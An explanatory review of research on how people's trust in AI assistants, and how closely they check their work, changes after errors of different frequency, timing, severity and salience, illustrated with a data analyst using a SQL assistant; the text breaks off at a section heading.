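If an assistant has a 10% error rate, the number of wrong reports in any ten will vary by chance. An analyst has a 35% chance of getting none, a 39% chance of getting one and a 26% chance of getting two or more. Two colleagues who use the same assistant can therefore form quite different opinions of it without either reasoning badly. Their opinions will diverge further if one notices errors that the other misses.

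The order and spacing of errors often affect people's trust. An analyst might react differently to two wrong reports if they come in consecutive weeks rather than six months apart, or in her first month with the assistant rather than after a year of good work. Under the updating rule, order and spacing make no difference, because the rule only counts successes and failures.

### What people will pay for a tool that fails

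In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) controlled how many errors people saw. Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts and guessed each time whether it would succeed. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten. Participants then saw a summary of its record and bid for the chance to use it on eight new diagrams, each worth $0.50 if the tool drew it correctly.

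For each new diagram, a computer drew a random price. Participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, while the others neither paid nor used it. Their best strategy was to bid exactly what using the tool was worth to them, because the bid determined only whether they bought, not what they paid.

| Errors seen in ten tasks | Mean bid | Expected value at that success rate |
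|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People who had seen more errors bid less, although the evidence for the second drop is weaker than for the first. But from one failure to five, bids fell by only $0.06, while the tool's expected value fell by $0.20. Taken at face value, these figures mean that people who saw one failure undervalued the tool by $0.18, and people who saw five undervalued it by $0.04.

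That comparison assumes that participants would do as well with the tool as the person in the demonstration. But they had to write their own prompts, and even a good tool can fail if the prompt is bad. Someone who expects her prompts to work 60% of the time should value the three tools at $0.27, $0.21 and $0.15. This would explain why the bids were low, but not why they fell so little.

Earlier experience could explain the rest. If she arrived expecting the tool to succeed 90% of the time, with S at 10, the ten demonstrations would move her estimate to 0.90, 0.80 or 0.70. After allowing for her prompts, she should then bid exactly $0.27, $0.24 or $0.21. Other assumptions would also fit, and nothing shows that participants reasoned this way, but the small drop in bids doesn't by itself show that people react too weakly to errors.

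Participants in this experiment also knew the tool's full record, unlike an analyst who misses some of her assistant's errors.

### Failures on easy tasks

Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool failed on. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest ones, such as a few boxes in a row, and others on the most complex. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to reduce trust more, because earlier studies had found that people think a model is less accurate when it fails at something easy. Mean bids were $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

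They also tested whether failures on easy tasks lowered bids at least as much as two additional failures on hard tasks, within a margin of five cents. One comparison passed and the other narrowly failed. But going from one error to five lowered bids by only six cents, so a five-cent margin is too wide for either result to mean much.

Participants may have learned something that the average bid doesn't show. The new diagrams ranged from simple to complex, so a participant who noticed that the tool failed only on simple ones could have bid less for those and more for the others without changing her average. It would be just as sensible for an analyst to judge an assistant's joins and charts separately.

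Difficulty did matter in two smaller results. Failures on easy tasks lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than failures on hard tasks. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five failures on easy tasks bid less than those who saw five on hard tasks. The second result is from an exploratory analysis, so it is only weak evidence that newcomers to AI react differently.

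The pattern of failures was also unusually easy to see because the ten demonstrations ran roughly from simplest to most complex, or the reverse. Anthis and colleagues expect that errors with no visible pattern would discourage people more, but they have not tested this.

### Two wrong reports in a row

If 10% of reports are wrong, an analyst who gets one every week has a better than one in three chance of receiving two wrong ones in a row at some point in a year. A run of errors can therefore be bad luck or a sign that something has broken.

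Suppose an analyst uses an assistant whose reports are normally right 90% of the time, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that a new fault is making 90% of them wrong. One wrong report should raise that chance to 32%, and a second wrong report immediately afterwards should raise it to 81%. If the second report is right instead, the chance should drop back to 5%. Her estimate of the probability that the next report will be correct should therefore fall from 86% to 64% after one error, and to 25% after two in a row. Two errors separated by months of correct reports would justify a much smaller drop.

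People also judge a long failure more harshly than a brief one. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looked for people in sequences of up to ten images. They rated it lower when it missed a person in more images, but were more lenient when the miss was very brief. A train that fails to detect a person for a moment may still detect them in time.

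An analyst has a similar second chance to notice an error when one wrong figure comes between correct ones, because the total jumps and then drops back. If the assistant instead uses the faulty join every week from week six onwards, reported revenue rises by 12% and stays there, which looks like growth.

### A bad start

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether people's trust recovers after they see early errors. They showed participants 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a name that an AI classifier had supposedly assigned. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right names first, and the others saw all the wrong names first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs. The analysis included 111 people, about half of whom had at least a year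 of university coursework in entomology.

The order of the errors made no detectable difference to the novices, who trusted the classifier and overestimated its accuracy either way. They may not have recognised many of the errors, because participants had to judge for themselves whether each name was right. Experienced participants who saw the right names first began with high trust and lost it as they saw the errors, while those who saw the wrong names first began with low trust that barely rose.

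The experienced participants who saw the right names first also had higher average trust, but much of that difference could come from averaging the ratings over the whole sequence. Under the updating rule, someone who starts with trust of 0.50 and S at 10 would average 0.66 over the eight ratings if the right names came first and 0.31 if the wrong names came first, but would end at 0.48 in either case.

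The accuracy estimates people gave after the last photograph are better evidence. Among experienced participants, those who saw the errors first gave lower estimates than those who saw them last, although both groups saw the same 40 photographs. Of the 27 who started with errors, only eight wrote that their trust had risen as the classifier improved. Eleven said they had never trusted it, and five said their trust had fallen further.

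No analyst would put up with 21 wrong reports before getting a right one, so the size of this effect is a poor guide to how analysts behave. The difference between the groups is more useful. An analyst who reads SQL may spot a bad join in her first week and distrust the assistant for months, while a colleague who can't read SQL sees a normal-looking total and forms no bad impression.

### A serious error at the end

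Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found that late errors reduced trust the most. Their 364 participants watched a classifier label 14 images, playing either a military operator looking for threats or a social media moderator protecting children from harmful pictures. The classifier made at most one mistake, flagging something harmless on the first image, on the last, or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had judged which mistakes were serious.

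Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the mistake was on the last image, ratings averaged 2.72 if it was serious and 3.35 if it was minor. With serious and minor mistakes combined, ratings averaged 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last.

Freel and colleagues conclude that people forgive late, serious mistakes more readily in social media than in a military setting, but the evidence is weak. They base this on finding reliable differences only among the military groups. In the social media role, a serious late mistake was also associated with a drop of about 0.55 points compared with seeing no mistake. Each group had only about 23 people, and the overall analysis found no reliable effect of role.

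In this experiment, the effect of an error's timing is also hard to separate from the recovery of trust afterwards. People who saw the mistake on the last image rated their trust immediately, while people who saw it on the first image had seen 13 correct answers before rating theirs. If the people who saw the mistake last had also seen 13 correct answers after it, the gap in trust might have disappeared. Recovery would also help to reconcile the experiment with the insect study, since trust recovers much more easily from one early mistake than from 21. Likewise, a manager who surveys analysts in the week after an error will find lower trust than one who waits until the end of the quarter.

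One participant explained a low rating by writing, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." A serious error shows how much harm a missed error can do, but it isn't necessarily stronger evidence that the next answer will be wrong. With Lijo's other figures and a 10% chance of error, an analyst should check for about 12 minutes if a missed error would take up ten hours, and for about 24 minutes if it would take up a hundred, even though her estimate of the assistant's reliability is the same in both cases. People who rate trust on a single scale may be mixing the chance of an error with the harm it would do.

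An error also changes how carefully people check the next few answers. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI coding agents, reports that participants detected silent defects more often when they immediately followed a visible failure. The advantage shrank if one correct interaction came in between. Several participants said they checked later tasks more carefully after a failure, and one had suspected a trap after learning of a failed task. Coding is closer to data analysis than insects or military images are. If the result carries over, the analyst will be most alert in week seven, and a clean report that week may make her less alert.

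### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Psychologists have studied a related problem in visual search, the task of finding a target such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in an X-ray. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. This is called the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

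Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than six radiologists did when they later read the same 100 cases in one session. The images were the same, so harder cases can't explain the difference.

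People can be much worse at spotting things that appear very rarely. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe three possible reasons why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People may stop looking sooner, demand more evidence before they call something a target, or pay less attention to the features that mark one. Neither making people wait before answering nor filming them while they search eliminates the effect.

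Planting extra targets helps. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. When the researchers added displays with known answers and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the real Ts. They also searched longer before deciding there was no T, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. But the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones. By analogy, planting double-counted orders in old reports may train an analyst to find double-counting but do little to help her notice a wrong date filter.

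Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce the share of rare errors that go unnoticed. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individual students missed 51% of those images on average, and taking a majority vote among several students increased the misses. If each of three reviewers independently has a 49% chance of catching an error, a majority of them will catch it only 48.5% of the time.

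A team of analysts would do much better to recheck a report whenever any member objects. Three such analysts would catch 87% of errors if their misses were independent, but people who work under the same conditions tend to miss the same errors. The team would also have more false alarms to investigate.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many of the misses behind the low-prevalence effect were hasty responses that people could correct if given the chance. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. The part of the effect that comes from haste probably doesn't apply to an analyst who spends ten minutes on a query.

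### Whether people check an accurate AI less closely

The nearest evidence on how people check somebody else's answer, rather than look for a T themselves, comes from face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people relied more on the more accurate of two AI systems, although nobody had told them how accurate either one was. In another experiment, people who had just completed a round with feedback in which every prediction was correct then made more errors when a prediction was wrong, which is another sign of complacency.

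In their first experiment, Kokje and colleagues varied only what 94 participants believed about the AI's accuracy, labelling the same system as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. It was actually right about 93% of the time. According to their statistical model, when the AI was wrong, a typical participant still answered correctly about 73% of the time under the 95% label and 79% under the 70% label. When the AI was right, the label made almost no difference. So believing that errors are rare made people worse at catching them, but only by about six percentage points for a 25-point difference in stated accuracy.

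The AI's confidence in an individual answer can have a similar effect. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, even though they gave its predictions too little weight overall. An analyst could therefore check less without trusting the assistant too much.

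People can also miss most of an AI's errors when errors are common. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 (30%) were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The first ten suggestions may have made the radiologists less careful, but no comparison group saw wrong suggestions first, so this is untested.

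### Whether a better assistant lets more errors through

These findings suggest that analysts may be less likely to catch each remaining error when an assistant makes fewer of them. That would not necessarily mean that more errors get through. At the rates Wolfe and colleagues reported, people viewing 1,000 displays would miss 35 of 500 targets (7%) when targets were common and 3 of 10 (30%) when they were rare.

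When an assistant becomes more accurate, more errors get through only if the share that analysts miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. Suppose an upgrade cuts an assistant's error rate from 10% of reports to 2%. An analyst who missed a quarter of the errors before the upgrade let through 25 per 1,000 reports. The upgraded assistant makes only 20 per 1,000, so she will let fewer through even if she stops checking. The upgrade is riskier for an analyst who used to check more carefully. If she missed only a tenth of the errors, she let through 10 per 1,000 reports, and she will let through more than that if she now misses over half.

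However, it is sensible to check somewhat less when the assistant improves. In Lijo's model, an analyst who checks the right amount lets through the same number of errors whether the assistant is wrong 10% or 2% of the time, so the upgrade only saves her time. Fewer errors get through only when the error rate drops below 0.85%, where checking is no longer worthwhile. The table uses the time figures from his example, and the last column includes time spent on checking, repairs and the later effects of missed errors.

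| Error rate | What the analyst does | Checking per report | Wrong reports sent per 1,000 | Total cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Checks the right amount | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 | 18.3 minutes |
| 2% | Checks as much as before | 12.3 minutes | 1.7 | 13.5 minutes |
| 2% | Checks the right amount | 4.3 minutes | 8.5 | 9.5 minutes |
| 2% | Stops checking | none | 20 | 12.0 minutes |

If the analyst stops checking, she sends out more than twice as many wrong reports as before the upgrade, yet the total time spent on checking and missed errors still falls by about a third, to twelve minutes per report. Other people now spend all twelve of those minutes dealing with errors she missed, up from about five with the old assistant. She sees only the checking time she has saved.

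The model may make the better assistant look safer than it is, for two reasons. First, it assumes that the analyst reads the whole report even after finding a mistake. If she stops at the first one, Lijo calculates that 0.60% of reports go out wrong when the assistant errs 30% of the time, 0.77% when it errs 10% of the time and 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time, so the share of wrong reports rises slightly as the assistant improves. Second, the model assumes that a minute of checking is equally effective however rare errors are, but the visual search experiments give some reason to doubt this. If rarity made each minute half as effective, 4.3 minutes of checking would catch only 35% of the errors, and 13 wrong reports per 1,000 would go out.

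People may also reduce their checking abruptly. When Lijo told an AI reviewer the true error rate, it tended to check everything or nothing, and switched near the point where checking stopped being worthwhile. Nobody has shown that analysts do the same, but an analyst who did could go straight from the first row of the table to the last.

The effect of rarity probably depends on the kind of check. Rare errors are likely easier to miss when an analyst reads a query line by line, because she is looking for something that usually isn't there, like a screener looking for a weapon in a bag. If she compares the total with the finance ledger, a gap of $120,000 is as obvious after fifty matching weeks as after two, but after fifty she may not bother to compare them. A spreadsheet formula could make the comparison for her every Monday.

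## How the salience of an error matters

An analyst who sees a report of −4 employees in a department will know at once that something is wrong, but she could read the week-six revenue report several times without suspecting the double count. The two errors differ in salience, which is how easily a person notices an error and recognises it as one.

Salience is separate from severity, which is how much harm an error does if nobody corrects it, and from surprise, which is how unexpected the error is given what the person thought the assistant could do. An error can surprise an analyst even if she would never have found it herself, for example when the finance team tells her that the assistant has been adding dollars to euros. Experiments often change salience and surprise together, because a mistake on an easy question is both easier to notice and less expected.

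### Four errors compared

Four errors an assistant might make are writing a query that crashes, reporting a negative headcount, double-counting revenue, and misreading a request for "active customers". In the last case, the company means paying customers, but the assistant's filter also includes everyone who has logged in this year.

| Error | Salience | Severity if it gets through | Surprise once known |
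|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Very high | Low, as there is no figure to send | Low |
| Headcount of −4 | High, if anyone reads that row | Usually low, as readers won't believe it | High, as a person would hardly ever report it |
| Revenue 12% too high | Low | High | Moderate, as human analysts double-count too |
| Non-paying "active customers" | Very low | Anything from trivial to very high | Low, as a new colleague could misread the term in the same way |

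These placements are judgments that depend on the reader and on what the assistant displays. Someone in finance who knows roughly what the region earned might find a 12% overstatement glaring. If every order is worth $200, the faulty join turns 5,000 orders into 5,600 rows, and an analyst who saw both numbers side by side would have a good chance of catching the error.

### Blatant mistakes

The most direct evidence on salience comes from four experiments by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*. They call a mistake blatant if even people with limited expertise confidently recognise it. In the second experiment people could use a predictive model to estimate quantities, and in the fourth they could use a large language model on a reasoning task. In both, people avoided the model more after blatant mistakes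 than after mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot, so the size of the mistake can't explain the difference.

People in these two experiments also avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided the algorithm. The third experiment directly replicated an influential earlier study of algorithm aversion, and its results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion in that study. Some of what Dietvorst and colleagues describe as a reaction to algorithms might therefore be a reaction to obvious mistakes, whether a person or an algorithm makes them.

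In the first experiment, people avoided an algorithm that made blatant mistakes, but less so when the researchers had boosted the participants' expertise. This may be because novices can recognise only the crudest mistakes and have little else to judge an algorithm by, while people with more knowledge can also see what it gets right. If so, an analyst who reads SQL should lose less trust after seeing a negative headcount than a manager who sees only the totals.

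The conference summary of this work gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it is good evidence that salience matters, but not how much it matters. It also doesn't show whether people avoided the algorithm because they noticed more of its mistakes or because they thought an obvious mistake revealed more about it.

### Noticing more errors

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) provide enough detail in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* to examine the first possibility. Their 225 participants read sentences in which shoppers described a jacket or a laptop they wanted. Each sentence was labelled "jacket" or "laptop", and participants said whether they agreed with the label. A sentence about pockets and a hood is easy to label, but one about buying "a new cheap one" is impossible to label because it fits both products.

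Three of the five groups saw the same 30 sentences, ten easy, ten difficult and ten impossible. Each of these groups saw eight wrong labels, so 73% were right, but the errors were all on easy sentences for one group, on difficult ones for another and on impossible ones for the third. Nobody learned the correct answers. At the end, participants estimated how many labels had been right.

| Where the eight wrong labels were | Labels accepted among those ten sentences | Labels accepted among all 30 | Estimated accuracy |
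|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 21% | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 58% | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 67% | 86% | 78% |

People rejected nearly all of the wrong labels on easy sentences. They accepted about four of the eight wrong labels on difficult sentences and about five of the eight on impossible ones. These estimates assume that they accepted correct labels on those sentences as often as the other groups did. One participant reported answering "affirmatively unless it was obvious" that the label didn't fit.

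The difference between the groups' accuracy estimates seems to come mainly from how many mistakes people noticed. People who saw mistakes on easy sentences had accepted 64% of the labels and estimated that 66% were right, which is roughly what they would have said if they had just counted the labels they accepted. The other two groups estimated a lower accuracy than their own answers implied, perhaps because they still doubted some of the labels they had accepted. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes count for more because they come to mind more easily when people estimate accuracy, but their figures don't require that explanation.

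The remaining two groups saw only correct labels. People estimated that 95% of the labels were right when all 30 sentences were easy, but 82% when they saw the mixture of easy, difficult and impossible sentences. An assistant that has to work with vague terms such as "active customer" may likewise seem unreliable even when it applies the company's definition correctly.

Participants in this experiment didn't know whether a person or a machine had produced the labels, so the results show how people judge a set of answers, not AI in particular.

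### Drawing a harsher conclusion from an easy failure

Researchers can test whether people also draw a harsher conclusion from an obvious failure only if those people notice every failure. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, ensured this by telling participants whether ChatGPT had been right. Participants estimated the chance that it had solved a hard maths problem, learned whether it had solved a different one, and then revised their estimate. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong.

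Among the 425 people who saw ChatGPT get a problem wrong, the estimate of ChatGPT fell further if the problem was easy. About 9% of people got a typical easy problem wrong, compared with 77% for a hard one. The fitted trend implies that an error on the easy problem lowered the estimate by about five percentage points more than an error on the hard one. When participants judged a human test-taker instead, the difference was about eleven points.

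Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, meaning that people assume an AI finds the same things hard as they do. That assumption was wrong on these problems. ChatGPT 3.5, the version they tested, solved 82% of the problems but did no better on those that people find easy. Failing an easy problem was therefore evidence of lower ability, but no stronger evidence than failing a hard one. That model is several generations old, and the failures of current models may match human difficulty either more closely or less closely.

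They found a larger effect with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Half saw reasonable misunderstandings and half saw unreasonable ones, although other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for instance, advice on where to install one is no help, but it is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food.

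The unreasonable mistakes reduced trust by 75% more than the reasonable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen unreasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about fifteen) went on to use Dewey. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents who turned away because of an unreasonable mistake may have given up a good tool.

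An assistant's manner can strengthen human projection. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people chose whether a human or an AI should solve each of a series of maths problems, and after each choice they saw whether their pick had solved it correctly. Humans did better on easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI did better on hard ones (66% against 23%). After 60 choices, 34% of the people whose AI had a name and a conversational style chose it for both easy and hard problems, compared with 15% of those who had used a "black box". They apparently took its success on hard problems as a sign that it could also do the easy ones. An analyst whose assistant chats like a colleague may likewise expect it to make only the mistakes a colleague would make, and so trust it too much after seeing a complex query and too little after seeing an obviously wrong total.

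### Weighing the result that difficulty made no difference

Anthis and colleagues found no reliable difference between what people would pay for a diagram tool after it failed on easy diagrams and after it failed on hard ones. This result conflicts less with the other studies than it seems to. Anthis and colleagues consider the two kinds of failure about equally salient in their experiment, so the two groups should have noticed similar numbers of errors. Only surprise should then have affected them differently. If an easy failure lowers the estimated chance of success by five points, as with ChatGPT's maths, it should lower the expected value of a $0.50 prize by 2.5 cents. The experiment found a difference of about one cent, but was too imprecise to rule out a difference of 2.5 cents.

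Other evidence also suggests that how obvious an error is matters less than whether one happened. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, an AI lost about 30 rating points when it missed a barely visible person near the tracks, and only about 12 more when the person was easy to see. The severity of an error can also lower trust. Ratings in the same study depended on how dangerous the miss was, and Freel and colleagues found lower trust after serious misclassifications than after minor ones.

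Together, the studies support two effects. People lose more trust after obvious errors mainly because they are more likely to notice them, and this effect is large when nobody tells them the right answer. Among errors that people know about, less expected ones lower trust somewhat more, though the size of this difference varies greatly between tasks. Analysts usually work without the right answer, so the first effect probably matters more for them.

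### Obvious errors in baggage screening

Unlike these studies, *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people checked after an obvious error. Its 280 participants, members of the public, looked for weapons and tools in X-ray images of baggage with help from an AI. They could accept the AI's answer, overrule it, or open the bag. Opening the bag always gave the correct answer but delayed the next bag by ten seconds, and participants had half an hour for an unstated number of bags.

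The AI was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. The researchers chose easy images for the three errors so that non-experts would notice them. For some participants, all three errors were false alarms, in which the AI flagged a harmless object. For the rest, they were misses, in which it overlooked a forbidden one. A miss is more severe because a weapon could get on board.

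Agreement with the AI fell sharply during the three errors, by a similar amount for misses and false alarms. During the errors, the odds that a participant would open a bag were about 3.4 times as high for false alarms as for misses, even though misses were the more severe error. Once the AI was right again, the two groups opened bags equally often, but people who had seen misses agreed with the AI slightly more than people who had seen false alarms, and rated it as less harmful.

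Wang and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their experiment. In most groups, the AI explained its answers, but only a false alarm came with a picture. For a miss, the explanation was a sentence saying that the AI had found nothing suspicious. The pictures could have prompted the extra checking and the lower ratings, so the results don't necessarily show that people worry about the wrong errors.

People may also have had less reason to open a bag after a miss than after a false alarm. Someone who can plainly see a knife in the image already knows that the AI is wrong, but someone looking at a harmless object that the AI has flagged may wonder whether it has detected something she can't see. Similarly, an analyst can tell that a query has crashed without investigating, but she may need to open the data to find out whether a suspicious total is wrong.

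The type of explanation also affected how easily people recognised the errors. Some participants saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, and others saw similar objects from its training data. During the three errors, people with the heat map agreed with the AI less often and made more accurate decisions. A picture of a real knife next to a harmless object may make the AI's mistake look plausible, whereas a heat map can show that the AI relied on the wrong part of the image. Similarly, row counts before and after a join could reveal a data-analysis assistant's mistake, whereas a similar total from last month could make the mistake look plausible.

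All the errors in this experiment were obvious, so it can't show whether people would have checked less or missed more if the errors had been subtle. Because the AI made no further mistakes, nobody missed one by going back to the usual amount of checking.

### Whether obvious errors draw checking to the wrong place

The findings on salience suggest an argument that an analyst's checking may be poorly aimed:

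1. Her trust falls when she notices an error.
2. The errors she notices are mostly the ones that her existing checks already catch.
3. When her trust falls, she checks more for errors like the ones she noticed.
4. So her checking increases where she needs it least.

An analyst who misses silent errors could put more trust in the assistant that leads her to send out more wrong reports. Suppose assistants A and B each get 92 of 100 reports right. A makes six obvious errors and two silent ones, while B makes two obvious errors and six silent ones. An analyst who only glances at the reports catches all the obvious errors and none of the silent ones. She thinks A is right 94% of the time and B 98%, but she sends out two wrong reports from A and six from B.

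If she used those estimates in Lijo's formula, she would decide to spend about ten minutes checking each of A's reports and four checking each of B's. But she already catches the obvious errors at a glance, so she should set her checking time by the silent errors that remain, which means about four minutes for each of A's reports and ten for each of B's.

Automatic repair can create the same problem within one assistant. Suppose A's supplier makes it retry any query that visibly fails. Four of the six obvious errors turn into correct answers, and the other two turn into believable wrong ones. A's accuracy rises to 96%, but the analyst now sees no errors and sends out four wrong reports per hundred instead of two.

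The jacket and laptop labels support the first premise well for people who work without feedback, as does the earlier finding by Jones and colleagues that an adviser's unconfirmed errors had no detectable effect on reliance. The second premise is true of errors the analyst finds herself, but not of errors others report to her. When finance tells her about the double count, she learns of a mistake her own checks missed, so she is checking in the right place if she then compares totals with the ledger.

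The third premise is the weakest. In a task where people identified faults with the help of an automated aid, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that the aid's failures affected both trust and complacency more than its correct recommendations did. That supports the idea that people become more watchful after a failure, but it doesn't show that they watch only for the same kind of failure. *Looks Fine to Me* found that people overseeing coding agents also became more alert to silent defects, so the extra alertness can spread to other kinds of error.

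But such alertness may not last. It faded quickly in the coding study, and in the baggage study the extra checking for false alarms stopped when the errors stopped. If an obvious error makes an analyst careful for one report, A's six obvious errors would make the analyst careful for only six of the next hundred. About 6% of silent errors would fall in those six reports if they occurred at random. The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong. Obvious errors probably do make people look for hidden ones, but for too short a time to catch many of them.

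Distrust can also do harm when it spreads from easy tasks to difficult ones. In two older experiments, people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. Those who had seen it fail on easy targets disagreed with it more on difficult ones, where they most needed its help, than people who had seen it fail only on difficult targets, and they did worse overall as a result. Similarly, an analyst who sees an obviously wrong headcount might decide to write a complicated join by hand, even though she is more likely than the assistant to make a mistake on it. Checking the assistant's join against a reliable total would avoid that risk.

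### When an obvious error points to hidden ones

Extra checking after an obvious error can be justified if the same fault has also caused errors that are harder to see. For example, the assistant might have produced the negative headcount by subtracting the people who have left since 2020 from the people hired since 2020, leaving out everyone who already worked there.

| Department | Staff at start of 2020 | Hired since | Left since | True headcount | Reported headcount |
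|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 12 | 3 | 7 | 8 | −4 |
| Support | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Sales | 5 | 45 | 8 | 42 | 37 |

Every figure in the last column is wrong, but only Legal's is impossible, because a headcount can't be negative. If the analyst replaces it with the true headcount, 8, the report no longer looks odd, but it is still 25 people short. A rule that rejects negative numbers would also miss the errors in the other two departments. She has to find out why the figure was negative and which other figures the same fault has changed.

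A crash caused by a lost database connection is just as salient, but it gives the analyst no reason to doubt the headcounts in the next report.

People may be too quick to assume that one failure implies others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

How much an obvious error should worry an analyst depends on whether obvious and silent errors tend to occur together. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant is working from an outdated description of the database. If it is, 20% of its reports will contain an obvious error and 30% a silent one. If it isn't, the figures are 2% and 4%. For simplicity, assume the two kinds of error are independent in each case.

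Before she sees any errors, she should put the chance of a silent error in the next report at 6.6%. One obvious error raises the chance that the description is outdated from 10% to 53%, which raises the chance of a silent error in the next report to about 18%. With Lijo's costs, she should then spend about 15 minutes checking that report instead of ten. It would be even better to spend some of that time inspecting the description, because updating it would lower the chance of a silent error to 4%.

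The absence of obvious errors is much weaker evidence. After ten reports with nothing visibly wrong, the chance of an outdated description falls from 10% to about 1.4%, but the chance of a silent error falls only from 6.6% to 4.4%. However many more such reports she gets, the chance of a silent error can't fall below 4%, because the assistant makes silent errors at that rate even when its description is up to date. By Lijo's formula, she should still spend about eight minutes on each report.

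## What analysts and SQL users do after an error

The experiments that track people's decisions after an error used tasks such as recognising pictures, judging legal cases and screening baggage. Studies of analysts and SQL users mostly record how people check an assistant's work in general. A few also record what people do in the minutes after something looks wrong, but they end too soon to show whether the reaction lasts.

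### The first few minutes after something looks wrong

Gu and colleagues observed the start of such a reaction. Their 22 analysts checked AI-written analyses using the code, a plain-language explanation and tables of the data at intermediate steps. Sometimes they followed the procedure to see what the AI had done, and sometimes they looked at the data to see whether it made sense. They often switched between the two, and their pattern of checking changed when they noticed a problem. In the revenue example, an analyst who grew suspicious while reading the query might turn to the joined table and find duplicate order numbers.

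Noticing a problem changes how an analyst checks the current answer. But Gu and colleagues deliberately studied a single round of checking, without follow-up requests, so their study doesn't show whether she checks the next answer differently.

*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* comes closer to ordinary work, because its ten participants used an agent, Anthropic's Claude Science, on their own tissue images. One doctoral researcher asked it to remove background signal from an image. The agent returned the image but kept running, and the researcher talked of stopping it because they couldn't tell what it was doing. The researcher then looked through its files and logs, opened the data in a separate image viewer called napari, and concluded that the agent had done the job correctly. When a check like this confirmed the agent's work, the biologists carried on with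 it.

The agent repeatedly failed to give another participant an interactive view of the cells, then offered static plots that the participant said were not what was needed. Within three minutes the participant was back in napari. Four of the ten biologists switched to napari, 17 times in all, and then returned to the agent with their judgments. They did one part of the work in a tool they knew and kept the agent for the rest, much as an analyst might write her own joins but still let the assistant draw the charts.

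These failures were impossible to miss, though. The biologists often had no independent reference to check a result against, so the study can't show how many silent errors they accepted.

People may be less patient with a tool that makes new mistakes while helping them fix old ones. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) describes an experiment by Ning and colleagues (2023) on repairing SQL that a model had written. One aid, a dialogue that asked users about the query, often introduced new errors. Users quickly grew frustrated with it and liked it least of the aids they tried. This is direct evidence of a reaction to errors, but it concerns preferences within one experiment, and the models were much weaker than those of 2026.

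### How much SQL users get right with an assistant

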